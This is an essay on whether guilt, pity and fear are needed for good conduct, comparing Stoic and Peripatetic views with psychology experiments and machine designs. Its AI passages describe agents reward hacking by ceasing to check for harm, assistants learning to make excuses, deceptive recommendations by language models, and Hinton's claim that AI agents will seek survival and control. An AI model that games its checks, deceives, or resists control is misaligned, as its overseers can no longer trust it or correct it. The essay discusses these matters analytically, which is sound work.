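June Tangney, a leading researcher on this distinction, associates guilt with apology and repair, and shame with hiding and lashing out. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* gives the usual explanation, which is that guilt is about a specific act and shame is about one's whole character, which is much harder to change. A man who thinks he forgot a friend's appointment can set an alarm for the next one, but if he thinks he is a hopeless friend, he has no obvious next step. However, according to *When style meets strategy*, recent researchers treat guilt and shame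 as overlapping experiences whose effects depend on the context.

Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt, shame and blaming other people soon after they entered jail. The researchers interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that year. Proneness to shame made no overall difference because it was linked to reoffending in two opposite ways. Inmates who were ashamed and blamed others reoffended more, while shame without blaming others went with less reoffending.

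These results support the Peripatetics up to a point. The researchers measured guilt first and reoffending later, so the reoffending cannot have caused the answers about guilt. The arrest records matter because people who lie about crimes may also lie about remorse. But guilt-proneness cannot be assigned at random, and the guilt-prone inmates may also have had steadier families or better prospects. Arrest records also include only the crimes the police discover.

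The results for shame should also make us less confident that guilt is the good emotion and shame the bad one. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* makes a related criticism of Tangney and Stuewig, who said that only psychopaths have no capacity for shame and that, among offenders, some shame is better than none. It challenges the idea that this is true only of such extreme groups. If a complete lack of shame is a bad sign in offenders, it may be a bad sign in other people too.

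A more serious problem is that the questionnaires can count an intention to repair as guilt, whether or not the person feels any pain. They describe situations and ask people how likely they would be to react in various ways. Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Jail Inmates' Proneness to Shame and Guilt*, tested a version for offenders on 550 inmates held on felony charges. In one situation from the general adult version, you realise at five o'clock that you have stood up a friend for lunch. The reaction that counts towards guilt is thinking that you should make it up to him as soon as possible. Since this doesn't mention pain, an agent that felt nothing could truthfully rate this reaction as very likely.

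In a 2017 meta-analysis of guilt, shame and concern for others, Tignor and Colvin found that people prone to guilt were slightly more concerned for others, with an average correlation of about 0.13. The link was stronger in studies that described situations to people, as Tangney's do, than in studies that gave them a checklist of feelings. So some of the benefit credited to guilt may come from a readiness to make amends, whatever the person feels.

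### Does feeling guilty change what people do?

To find out whether guilt causes better behaviour, researchers have to induce guilt. Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au did this in 2003 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. They had some players write about a time when they had felt guilty. Among players who had been uncooperative until then, those who did this writing went on to cooperate more than the others. In a second study, people divided money with a partner. Those who felt guilty after making selfish offers were more generous a week later than those who made selfish offers and felt no guilt.

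The first study is better evidence that the emotion matters, because the researchers decided who would write about guilt. The writers had learned nothing new about the game or their partner, so a new judgement that they had cheated someone can't easily explain the change. But writing about an old wrong also reminds people of their standards, and that reminder might have had the same effect without the unpleasant feeling. In the second study, the people who felt guilty may simply have been more considerate to begin with.

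De Hooge, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans reported in 2007 that guilt increased cooperation only among people who usually put themselves first. People who already cared about their partner's result did not need guilt to cooperate. This finding fits the second-best argument, in which emotion makes up for a weakness that better people lack.

An experiment by Astrid Hopfensitz and Ernesto Reuben comes closer to the Peripatetics' own claim, which was about rebuke. Players could pay to punish a partner who had exploited them, and the partner could pay to punish them in return. Players who became angry at being punished tended to retaliate, but those who also felt guilt or shame retaliated less and cooperated more afterwards. This is much what the Peripatetics would have predicted. However, the researchers observed these emotions rather than inducing them, so the emotions may partly reflect whether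 a player thought the punishment was fair.

Guilt can also lead people to treat someone else badly. In a series of experiments, de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011, *What Is Moral About Guilt?*) found that guilty people did more for the person they had wronged, but left other people worse off rather than themselves. Similarly, the man who forgot his friend's appointment might make it up to her by breaking a promise to drive his sister. An observer who counted only what he did for his friend would conclude that guilt had improved his behaviour, and would miss the harm to his sister.

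Guilt can also go away before it should. *The exemplary social emotion guilt* (De Hooge, 2012) reports five experiments in which another person repaired the damage that someone had caused. The wrongdoers then felt less guilty and were less inclined to make amends. The man would probably have felt better if a neighbour had driven his friend to the clinic, though he had let her down just as badly. This suggests that guilt depends more on unrepaired damage than on the relationship. When people can't repair the damage, guilt may turn into self-punishment. A father in a play by Terence, quoted by Cicero, thinks he wrongs his son less as long as he makes himself miserable, though his misery does nothing for the son.

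Because guilt hurts, it also gives people a reason not to find out what they have done. AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* describes a study comparing guilt and shame among nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries. People acted less selfishly when they knew how their choices affected others, which the researchers attribute to guilt. Concern about what others might think had little effect. But people often chose to stay ignorant of the consequences. The researchers inferred guilt partly from what people knew, so plain concern for the other person could explain some of the less selfish behaviour. Guilt more easily explains why people avoided knowing, since someone who only wanted to do right would want to know.

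Together these experiments support the claim that guilt often helps people act well. They do not show that people need guilt to do so, because none of them completely separates the pain of guilt from the judgement "I have wronged her" and from the intention to make amends.

### Why a costly emotion might pay

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that the capacity for guilt can benefit the person who has it, even though it seems to put him at a disadvantage against someone who lacks it. Suppose someone wants a business partner whom she cannot supervise. A purely calculating partner will steal whenever he can get away with it. Promising not to steal won't help him get hired, because he would have no reason to keep the promise when she isn't watching. A partner who would feel terrible about stealing has such a reason, so his capacity for guilt commits him in advance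 to pass up theft that would pay. If she can tell which candidate he is, she will hire him, and he will earn more than the calculating man.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how strong the guilt must be. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows what a player gets when guilt reduces his payoff.

| What the player does | If the partner cooperates | If the partner cheats |
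|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Cheats and feels no guilt | 5 | 1 |
| Cheats and always pays a guilt cost of 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Cheats and pays a guilt cost of 3 only for cheating a cooperator | 2 | 1 |

Without guilt, a player does better by cheating whatever his partner does. If guilt lowers his payoff from cheating by *g*, then against a cooperator he gets 5 − *g* by cheating and 3 by cooperating, so he cooperates when *g* is more than 2.

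But if he feels guilty about cheating anyone, then against a cheat he gets −2 by cheating back and 0 by cooperating. He therefore cooperates every time, and a partner who knows this will cheat him and get 5 in every round. Unconditional guilt that lowers his payoff by between 1 and 2 is worse still, because he then cheats honest partners and gives in to dishonest ones.

Guilt that applies only to cheating a cooperator avoids this. The player now cooperates with cooperators and cheats cheaters. He usually has to choose before he knows what his partner will do. If he thinks his partner will cooperate with probability *q*, he expects 3*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from cheating, so he should cooperate if *q* is more than one half. Two such players can therefore settle into either trusting or cheating each other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who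 can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

Frank argues that guilt is an advantage only if honest people can find each other. Suppose that half the population is honest and half cheats, and that the honest always cooperate because they cannot be sure whom they have met. Two honest partners earn 3 each, two cheats earn 1 each, and in a mixed pair the cheat earns 5 and the honest person nothing. If a share *a* of the honest have honest partners, the honest earn 3*a* on average. The same share of cheats are then paired with other cheats, so cheats earn 5(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 5 − 4*a*. The honest do better only if *a* is above five-sevenths, about 71 per cent. Random pairing would give only 50 per cent of them honest partners, so they need to be fairly good at recognising one another.

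Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability in 1993. They let strangers talk for half an hour, then asked them to predict what the others would do in a private, one-off prisoner's dilemma. About a quarter of all players cheated, compared with more than half of those whom others had expected to cheat. The predictions were evidently better than chance, but they may not have relied on signs of guilt, since the players could also discuss the game and make promises.

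Guilt can also benefit the individual in ways other than recognition. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, Cailin O'Connor reviews models in which it does so because other people reciprocate and punish. In a stag hunt, guilt helps those who have fairly cooperative partners, especially if they deal repeatedly with the same neighbours. It can also make people willing to offer an apology that involves a sacrifice, which a cheat would find less worthwhile. These models show when a tendency like guilt could have evolved, but not that it did evolve for these reasons, and none of them depends on how guilt feels.

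### Guilt as a variable in a machine

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed a guilt variable for an armed military robot. The robot estimated how much harm an attack would do to civilians and their property, and the variable rose if the attack did more harm than estimated. When the variable passed set thresholds, the software switched off some of the robot's weapons, and eventually all of them. The variable could not fall during a mission.

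It is sensible to stop a machine from shooting after it has misjudged civilian harm, but this works more like a circuit breaker than like remorse. The robot does little that resembles repentance. It does nothing for the people it has injured, and it does not work out why its estimate was wrong. It also registers no guilt if the number of civilians it kills matches its estimate.

Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts, Luis Martinez-Vaquero and The Anh Han studied guilt among simulated agents in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017). Each agent played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and counted its own transgressions. When the count reached a threshold, a guilt-prone agent gave up some of its payoff, which represented an apology or self-punishment. More successful strategies then spread through the population. Agents that made this sacrifice regardless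 of how their partners behaved lost out to agents that felt no guilt. Cooperation could thrive when guilt-prone agents made the sacrifice only if a partner who had cheated also showed guilt. This matches the lesson of the table, but in a population instead of between two players.

In an earlier model of broken agreements, from 2015, the same four researchers found that apology and forgiveness could keep cooperation going despite frequent mistakes, provided that apologising required a large enough sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too small, an agent can gain by cheating, apologising and cheating again.

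Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han extended this work in *The Evolutionary Advantage of Guilt* (2025). They compared social guilt, which requires an agent to make an effort to find out whether its partner also feels guilt, with non-social guilt, which takes less effort because it depends only on the agent's own conduct. When any agent could meet any other, guilt survived only under fairly narrow conditions. It did better in networks where agents dealt with their neighbours, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met each other. Even non-social guilt could survive inside these clusters. Whether non-social guilt is a mistake therefore depends on who the agent will meet, and a designer whose agent will bargain with strangers cannot count on those strangers being prone to guilt.

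In all these simulations, guilt is a number with rules attached, so they are good evidence that a functional substitute for guilt can sustain cooperation, at least in a simple game. But the programmers labelled one of the two moves as cheating beforehand, so the agents didn't have to do the hardest part, which is working out that they had done wrong.

A guilt penalty also creates the temptation that the 20-country study found in people. An agent can lower its recorded guilt by behaving better or by no longer checking for harm. Engineers call the second option reward hacking, which means meeting the literal terms of a test or reward while failing the task it was meant to measure. A designer can reduce the risk by having a separate system measure the harm, or by rewarding the agent for reporting it.

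### What repentance takes

Suppose an artificial assistant promises to book a taxi to the clinic for the friend in the earlier story, but fails to do so. To act as a repentant person does, it needs to do five things.

- It must recognise the fault. Error-correcting software is good at this when it has the right standard, such as a list of promised bookings to compare with actual ones. But if its only standard is how fast it closes requests, the missed taxi may look like a success.
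- It must own the fault. A log can show whether the assistant or the taxi firm caused the failure, and many learning methods adjust whichever parts of a system contributed to an error. This covers the causal side. Owning a fault also means not blaming others for it, and in the jail study that made the difference between destructive and useful shame. An assistant whose ratings depend on its excuses will learn to make them.
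- It must repair the damage. Ordinary error correction improves the next booking and leaves this passenger on the pavement. The assistant needs a record of whom it has let down and what it owes them, and limits on what it may take from others to pay the debt, or it will repeat the injustice that de Hooge found.
- It must change in a lasting way. A corrected program can keep its resolutions better than a person does. But an assistant built on a language model may admit a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next, because the admission does not alter the underlying model. Someone has to store the correction or retrain the system.
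- It must give a credible signal that it has changed. A person's apology carries some weight because it is unpleasant to make and the signs of guilt are hard to fake. An assistant can print a moving apology at no cost, so its words prove very little. A refund, an open log or a test that it used to fail and now passes would be better evidence.

Most of this is ordinary engineering, and nothing on the list clearly requires pain, although some people will think that remorse without feeling is not remorse. The first item is the weak point, because an error-correcting system looks for departures from its standard, which can't reveal faults in the standard itself. Alcibiades had the same difficulty, since he was doing splendidly by the standards of rank and wealth and needed Socrates to tell him that he was not doing well. An assistant in his position needs to be able to treat someone else's complaint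 as evidence that its goals are wrong, even when its own checks find no errors.

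## Pity and helping others

People feel guilt about harm they have done, but they can feel pity for anyone who suffers harm, whoever caused it. The Peripatetics said that pity moves people to help those who suffer undeservedly. To judge whether they were right, we first have to distinguish pity from several things people confuse with it.

Suppose a passenger on a night train sees a young man across the aisle read a message and begin to cry. She may become sad herself before she knows what the message says. This is empathy in the sense of shared feeling. Or she may feel sorry for him and want things to go better for him, without being frantic as he is. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, calls this empathic concern, an emotion directed towards another person in need. She may instead feel personal distress, finding the crying so upsetting that she moves to another carriage,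 which relieves her distress as effectively as helping him would.

Pity in the ancient sense is pain at someone's undeserved misfortune. Suppose a train passenger pities a young man who is crying. She might stop pitying him if she learned that he was crying over money he had stolen and lost. The train's guard has settled benevolence, a standing readiness to help, so she asks him whether he needs anything, as she asks every passenger in trouble, whatever she feels that night.

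All of these differ from working out what the young man feels and why, which *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) calls cognitive empathy. Confidence tricksters need a lot of cognitive empathy to deceive people.

### Helping without pity

Cicero asked why anyone should pity people rather than help them. He said we should relieve other people's sorrows if we can, but not take on sorrows for their sake. Seneca's *On Clemency* describes a wise man who lives like this. He willingly does everything that people who feel pity do. He comforts people who are weeping, but does not weep with them. He gives his hand to the shipwrecked, shelter to the exile and money to the poor, and he even buries criminals.

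Seneca's reason is partly practical. He says that people in sorrow are bad at assessing a situation and thinking of something useful to do. He adds that people who feel pity respond to misfortune without considering what caused it, so some weep for the worst criminals and would let them out of prison if they could. Seneca thinks this is a mistake, though a less dangerous one than cruelty.

Seneca says that people who want to seem tender-hearted fling money at beggars and shrink from touching them. He compares pity to eyes that water at the sight of someone else's sore eyes. These are recognisable descriptions of personal distress and shared feeling, but they do not fit empathic concern. Seneca's sage, who looks kindly on everyone in trouble, seems to have something like empathic concern.

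Spinoza thought reason could lead people to do anything that passive emotions lead them to do, including helping others out of pity. In his *Ethics* he says pity is bad in itself, because it is a pain, and useless to anyone who lives by reason. He adds that people who are easily moved by another's tears often regret what they do, partly because the tears may be false. But he calls a person inhuman if neither reason nor pity moves him to help.

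Neither philosopher offers an example of someone who helps reliably without feeling pity. Medieval theologians thought they had one, because they believed that God is merciful and cannot suffer. In his eleventh-century *Proslogion*, Anselm of Canterbury tried to reconcile these beliefs by describing a functional substitute for pity. He argued that we experience the effect of God's compassion, but God does not experience the feeling. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides took the same approach in his twelfth-century *Guide for the Perplexed*. He argued that we call God merciful because living things receive protection before and after birth that we would give out of tenderness. Augustine similarly thought that we call angels compassionate because of what they do.

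Maimonides wanted rulers to copy it. A governor should be merciful to some people and severe to others according to what they deserve, and never out of passion. He should be able to condemn someone to death by fire without anger or loathing, thinking only of the person's guilt and the benefit to everyone else. Maimonides says that acts of mercy should be more frequent than punishments. Yet he also defends the biblical command to wipe out seven nations, arguing that it removed an obstacle to knowing God and was not cruel. A ruler who accepted that reasoning and felt no pity would have little to stop him from ordering similar killings.

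The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed this danger in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, believes he is doing wrong by helping the slave Jim escape, but he feels for Jim and cannot hand him over. Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that they should be proud of having overcome such feelings. Bennett thought people should check their principles against their sympathy, though he did not think sympathy is always right. Unlike the Stoic sage, who has no bad principles, any real governor might need this check.

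### Kant and the dying friend

Kant agreed with much of what the Stoics said about pity. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), he describes a Stoic who wants a friend so that he can stand by him in poverty or sickness, but who asks "What is it to me?" when he cannot save him. Kant calls this way of thinking sublime. He argues that if I come to feel my friend's pain and can do nothing for him, two people suffer instead of one, and nobody can have a duty to increase the suffering in the world.

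But Kant distinguishes between two ways of sharing feelings. One spreads between people who live near each other, as warmth or a disease does, without their choosing it. The other is free, because it depends on the will to take part in what others feel, and only this one is obligatory. Kant thinks we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion as a means to the free kind, so he advises us not to avoid sickrooms.

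Scholars disagree about whether the free kind of sympathy is a duty in itself or only an aid to helping. Schoenecker, in *Sympathie als praktische Teilnehmung*, criticises Mark Timmons for reading it as an aid. If it is only an aid, the Stoic who turned away from his dying friend did nothing wrong, since he could not have helped. But if taking part in a friend's fate is itself a duty, he failed his friend. Most people would probably say he did, though they might find it hard to say what good his staying and caring would have done.

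### Elaine and the electric shocks

Experiments can partly settle whether pity makes people helpful, but they are hard to interpret because a kind act may have a selfish motive. Someone who helps a crying stranger, for example, may only want the crying to stop. Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain.

Batson and four colleagues tested this in 1981, in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* Women students watched another student, "Elaine", receiving electric shocks on what they thought was live television. Elaine explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her afraid of shocks. The researchers asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students knew that if they refused they could leave, while others knew they would have to keep watching.

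In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that a student who wants to end her own discomfort should help less when leaving is easy, because leaving would end it. If she wants Elaine's suffering to end, an easy way out should make no difference, because leaving would not stop the suffering.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied the students' concern by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values either resembled their own or did not. In the second, they gave everyone a placebo pill and told some students that it would make them feel warm and sensitive. These students attributed their concern to the pill and noticed mainly their distress. Students who were told that it would make them uneasy attributed their distress to the pill and noticed mainly their concern. The table gives the percentage who offered to take the shocks.

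| Students | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: unlike Elaine | 18 | 64 |
| First experiment: like Elaine | 91 | 82 |
| Second experiment: mainly distress | 33 | 75 |
| Second experiment: mainly concern | 83 | 58 |

The groups had only 11 or 12 students each, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. But In-Mind counts more than half a dozen experiments with this logic, and in all of them people with little concern helped less when they could easily escape.

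The concerned students might have helped for other selfish reasons, such as avoiding guilt or cheering themselves up. Batson's group spent a decade testing these explanations. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) conclude that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person.

Robert Cialdini had earlier argued that people help in order to relieve their own sadness. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) offer a subtler explanation. They suggest that when we take another person's point of view, we see more of ourselves in them, which they call oneness. If oneness explains why we help, helping is not selfless, because the line between self and other has blurred. In three studies, they asked students to think of someone they knew, from a near stranger to a close relative, and to imagine,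 for example, that this person had just been evicted. The students chose among increasingly demanding kinds of help and rated their feelings. Students who felt more concern offered more help, but concern no longer predicted helping once the researchers accounted for oneness, even when the person was a near stranger.

These students only said what they would do and did not have to help anyone. The analysis also depends on separating ratings of concern and oneness, which rise together, though Cialdini's team found that more severe need raised concern but not oneness. Batson and his colleagues replied in the same year with experiments in which measures of self-other merging did not explain why concerned people helped. In a larger, preregistered online study in 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues found that concern predicted the quality of people's messages of support, but self-other overlap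 did not.

The philosopher Joshua May has a more basic objection. Someone who offers her evicted friend a sofa knows which of them has lost a home. Seeing herself in her friend may explain why she cares, but her friend is still the one who is homeless, and the helper gives up her own sofa.

In Cialdini's view, people help because they perceive a shared identity with the other person, and compassion is mainly a signal of that perception. This view would suit the Stoics. Hierocles, a Stoic, similarly advised people to picture their relatives, fellow citizens and the rest of humanity in circles around themselves, and to draw the outer circles inwards. The evidence now seems to favour Batson, but that does not mean helping requires concern. Batson (2009) accepts that much of the helping by children and other primates probably does not come from empathy, and he does not claim that empathy is the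 only source of altruism.

The experiments show that personal distress is not a feeling to rely on. It makes people help when they cannot get away, and in ordinary life they nearly always can. The same would apply to a machine, which might simply turn its camera away from the person suffering. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot that really felt pain at people's suffering might even try to remove the source of the pain, which could be the person.

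### Bloom's case against empathy

Even a feeling that reliably makes people help may make them help the wrong people. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy works like a spotlight, focusing on one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves, and neglecting everyone else. It also does not grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel a thousand people's pain a thousand times as strongly as one person's.

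People making this case often cite experiments by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007). The researchers paid people five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no difference in donations between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. Bloom's argument should therefore not rely heavily on the 2007 result.

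In 1995, Batson and his colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the drug more or had waited longer. About a third of the students told to stay objective moved her up, compared with almost three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

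Bloom wants people to replace empathy, by which he means sharing others' feelings, with compassion, by which he means caring about others without sharing their pain. This is close to Seneca's position. But the instruction to imagine Sheri's feelings is a standard way to produce empathic concern, which is much closer to Bloom's compassion than to the empathy he attacks. So compassion may need supervision too. People who neglect numbers are also not always unable to feel more. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that people felt less for many victims than for one mainly when they expected to be asked for money. They seem to have suppressed their feelings to avoid the expense.

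Bloom's claim that caring need not hurt has better support. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) trained volunteers first to share the feelings of suffering people, and later to practise compassion by wishing well to someone close to them and then to strangers. Before and after each stage, the volunteers watched videos of people in distress. Empathy training made them feel worse and increased activity in brain areas that also respond to a person's own pain. Compassion training undid the bad feelings, increased the good ones, and increased activity in different brain areas. A comparison group who trained their memory did not show these changes.

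All the volunteers did the two kinds of training in the same order, and people's feelings about a video are not evidence that they will help anyone. In an earlier experiment, though, Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) found that people who had briefly trained in compassion helped strangers more in a computer game than people who had trained their memory.

This warm, painless compassion looks very much like the goodwill that the Stoics allowed the sage. It also partly fills the gap in their list of good feelings, because someone who wishes a sick child well is looking ahead to the child's recovery and need not be pained by the illness. If the training works as Klimecki and Singer think, Seneca's calm helper is at least psychologically possible, though he would still have feelings.

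### Giving a machine a stake in others

Engineers have tried to build mechanisms that serve the same function as pity. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman, 2019) proposes one such mechanism. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring it in the long run. An empathic agent also estimates how good another agent's position would be for itself if the two swapped places, and combines the two values.

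Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that forces a cyclist to swerve or a slow route that does not. If it gives the cyclist's position a weight *w* and its own a weight 1 − *w*, it compares these totals:

| Route | Value to robot | Value of cyclist's position | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Slow | 7 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The fast route scores 10 − 8*w* and the slow route scores 7 + *w*, so the robot takes the slow route if *w* is more than one-third. Bussmann and his colleagues tested the method in two simple grid worlds, where it showed some promise in reducing harm to the other agent.

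The method fails when the other agent's needs differ from the robot's. Suppose the robot is waterproof and the fast route runs through a puddle beside a bus stop. Because getting wet does not harm it, the robot gives the position of a person at the bus stop a value of 8 whichever route it takes. The fast route then scores 10 − 2*w* and the slow one 7 + *w*, so the robot chooses the fast route for any weight *w* below 1. Giving more weight to other people does not help if the robot is wrong about what is bad for them. Bussmann and his colleagues were aware of this and assumed only that some harms, such as physical injury, are bad for everyone.

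Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio proposed another method in 2024, called self-other overlap. They give a language model pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are about the model or someone else, and train it so that its internal activity becomes more similar for the two. They first tried it on simulated agents, and then on language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. In the main test, a burglar called Bob plans to steal one of two objects, and the model recommends a room to him. Training cut the share of deceptive recommendations from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a small model, and from 100 per cent to 9.3 and 2.7 per cent in two larger ones.

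These effects are large, but this is an odd test of kindness, because the honest answer helps a burglar find a valuable object and the deceptive answer protects it. The method is also open to May's objection to Cialdini, that to help the cyclist, an agent has to know that the cyclist is the one in danger. The researchers checked that their models could still tell their own preferences from Bob's, which is somewhat reassuring. But reducing the distinction between self and other gives an agent less reason to deceive people, which is different from giving it a reason to help them.

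Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposes that developers make AI systems care about people as mothers care about babies. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk in Las Vegas in which he argued that any intelligent AI agent will soon try to stay alive and to get more control. He thinks people will not be able to dominate such systems, and the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He also expects the instinct to last, because an AI mother would not want to lose it and see her children die. He repeated this argument in an interview for Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* and on Canadian radio in February 2026.

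Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Geoffrey Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own plan. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants engineers to build systems that can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. Some guardrails would be simple, such as not running people over, and others would be subservience and empathy. He notes that parental instincts have the useful side effect of leading many animals to look after helpless creatures of other species. LeCun lists empathy alongside the rule against running people over, but empathy is much harder to write down.

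Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that Hinton treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. She prefers governance and accountability, and cites Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on a body's chemistry, which computers lack. She quotes Hinton's remark that "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as an advantage, but it is the main drawback for anyone who wants to hold an AI system to account.

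The analogy is weak even without these objections. A good mother responds to her baby's needs but often overrules what her child wants, so a machine with her instincts might look after people without obeying them. Her care is also partial, a fault Bloom finds in empathy, and she would not trade her own child for five of her neighbour's. If Hinton is right that a caring machine would protect its own instinct, a machine with a slightly wrong version of care would protect that too. Researchers have found a representation of "loving" inside a language model, but this is far from showing that the model has an attachment that holds under pressure.

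### What pity adds to a fixed weight

The delivery robot could give the right weight to other people's welfare, and have a correct view of what is bad for them, and still drive past a man lying in a doorway because it never worked out that he was ill. The weight it gives to his welfare can only make it respond to his illness if the illness is already in its calculation.

People with good principles can also fail to help someone who is suffering. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 students at a theological seminary, one at a time, to give a talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. Some of the students were on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan. The students presumably had settled benevolence, but it did not make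 most of those who were late stop. Pity might not have made them stop either, since a person has to notice that someone is suffering before he can pity him. But people who feel for others may be quicker to notice. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 who had not. They found that frightened faces produced a stronger response in the donors' amygdala, a brain region that helps to detect what matters. The study had few donors and no measurements from before they donated, so it cannot show that this sensitivity made them generous.

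A machine without pity could still detect that someone needs help if its designers built it to recognize signs such as a fall or a failure to answer. But the designers would have to choose those signs beforehand, and people in trouble do not always show them.

Pity can also lead people to put one person's emergency first when adding up everyone's welfare may not. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician, Jones, lying under fallen equipment in a television station and receiving painful shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If a million viewers would each lose 0.01 units of welfare and Jones is losing 1,000, the viewers' total loss is 10,000, and an agent that adds up welfare with equal weights leaves him there. Most people would turn off the match. Ignoring the numbers, as pity does, seems right here, or at least less wrong than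 adding them up. Bloom could fairly reply that ignoring the numbers also moved Sheri Summers ahead of sicker children. A designer could add a rule that small losses never outweigh a severe one, however many people share them, but would then have to decide how large a loss can be and still count as small.

Urgency also depends partly on timing. A robot that plans its whole route in the morning needs something like Simon's interrupt to change its plans at noon.

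An artificial agent that gives a fixed weight to other people's welfare ought to help more persistently than a person moved by pity, because the weight does not fade as pity can. In September 2015, newspapers printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Greece. Slovic and colleagues (2017) found that donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose greatly within days and fell back within weeks, though the war went on.

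Staying with one person until she is all right is different from caring steadily about people in general. A neighbour who feels sorry for an old woman after a fall will ring the next day to ask how she is. An emergency system that gives her welfare the right weight may send an ambulance, mark the call complete and take the next one. To follow up as the neighbour does, the system would have to keep the case open until someone had found out whether she was better.

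## Fear, caution and diligence

The Peripatetics thought that all diligence depends on fear. But careful people have several different motives, and fear is only one of them.

A hospital pharmacist working alone at night is about to send up a syringe for a baby when she notices that she misplaced the decimal point, making the dose ten times too large. Her heart pounds with fear, an emotion about a particular danger that seems close. After her shift, she lies awake wondering whether she made another mistake that she didn't catch. This is anxiety, which is about vague or uncertain dangers. It can last for days because nothing happens to confirm the danger or rule it out.

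From then on she works out every baby's dose twice. If she does so calmly, because she knows how easy it is to misplace a decimal point, she is being cautious. Risk aversion is different. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same or a higher average value, as when someone takes £45 instead of tossing a coin for £100 or nothing. The hospital also requires a second person to check every baby's dose. If she wakes a colleague to do this when she is already certain of the dose, she is respecting a rule.

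### When nobody is watching

Cicero's list of useful fears includes fear of the laws and the magistrates, which affects only people who think they may be caught. It also includes fear of poverty, death and pain, which can follow from carelessness even if nobody sees it, as when a farmer neglects his fields and becomes poor. Fear of disgrace is harder to classify, because a person may dread other people's contempt or dread doing something that deserves it.

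The Stoics distinguished fear from caution. Shogry explains that they regarded fear of a bad reputation as a mistake, because reputation is neither good nor evil, but allowed the sage a calm caution about deserved blame. Shogry suggests that they also recognised a shame that ordinary people feel at acting badly, though his evidence is one brief remark in Diogenes Laertius.

It matters which of these motives the pharmacist has if she can skip the second check without anyone ever knowing.

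| What moves her | Does she still have a reason to get the check? |
|---|---|
| Fear of dismissal | No |
| Fear of what her colleagues will think | No |
| Fear for the baby | Yes, unless she is sure of the dose |
| Caution about acting carelessly | Yes, if she knows that people who feel sure can be wrong |
| Respect for the rule | Yes, even if she is sure |

Half of Cicero's list therefore does not help when the hospital depends on her most. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics thought that virtue is worth choosing for itself and "not from hope or fear". A Peripatetic could correctly answer that fear for the baby is still fear, but it is not on Cicero's list. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* also gives a reason to doubt that fear extends to wrongdoing as such, since it observes that we fear only great pains and losses, and so are not frightened by the prospect of being wicked or stupid.

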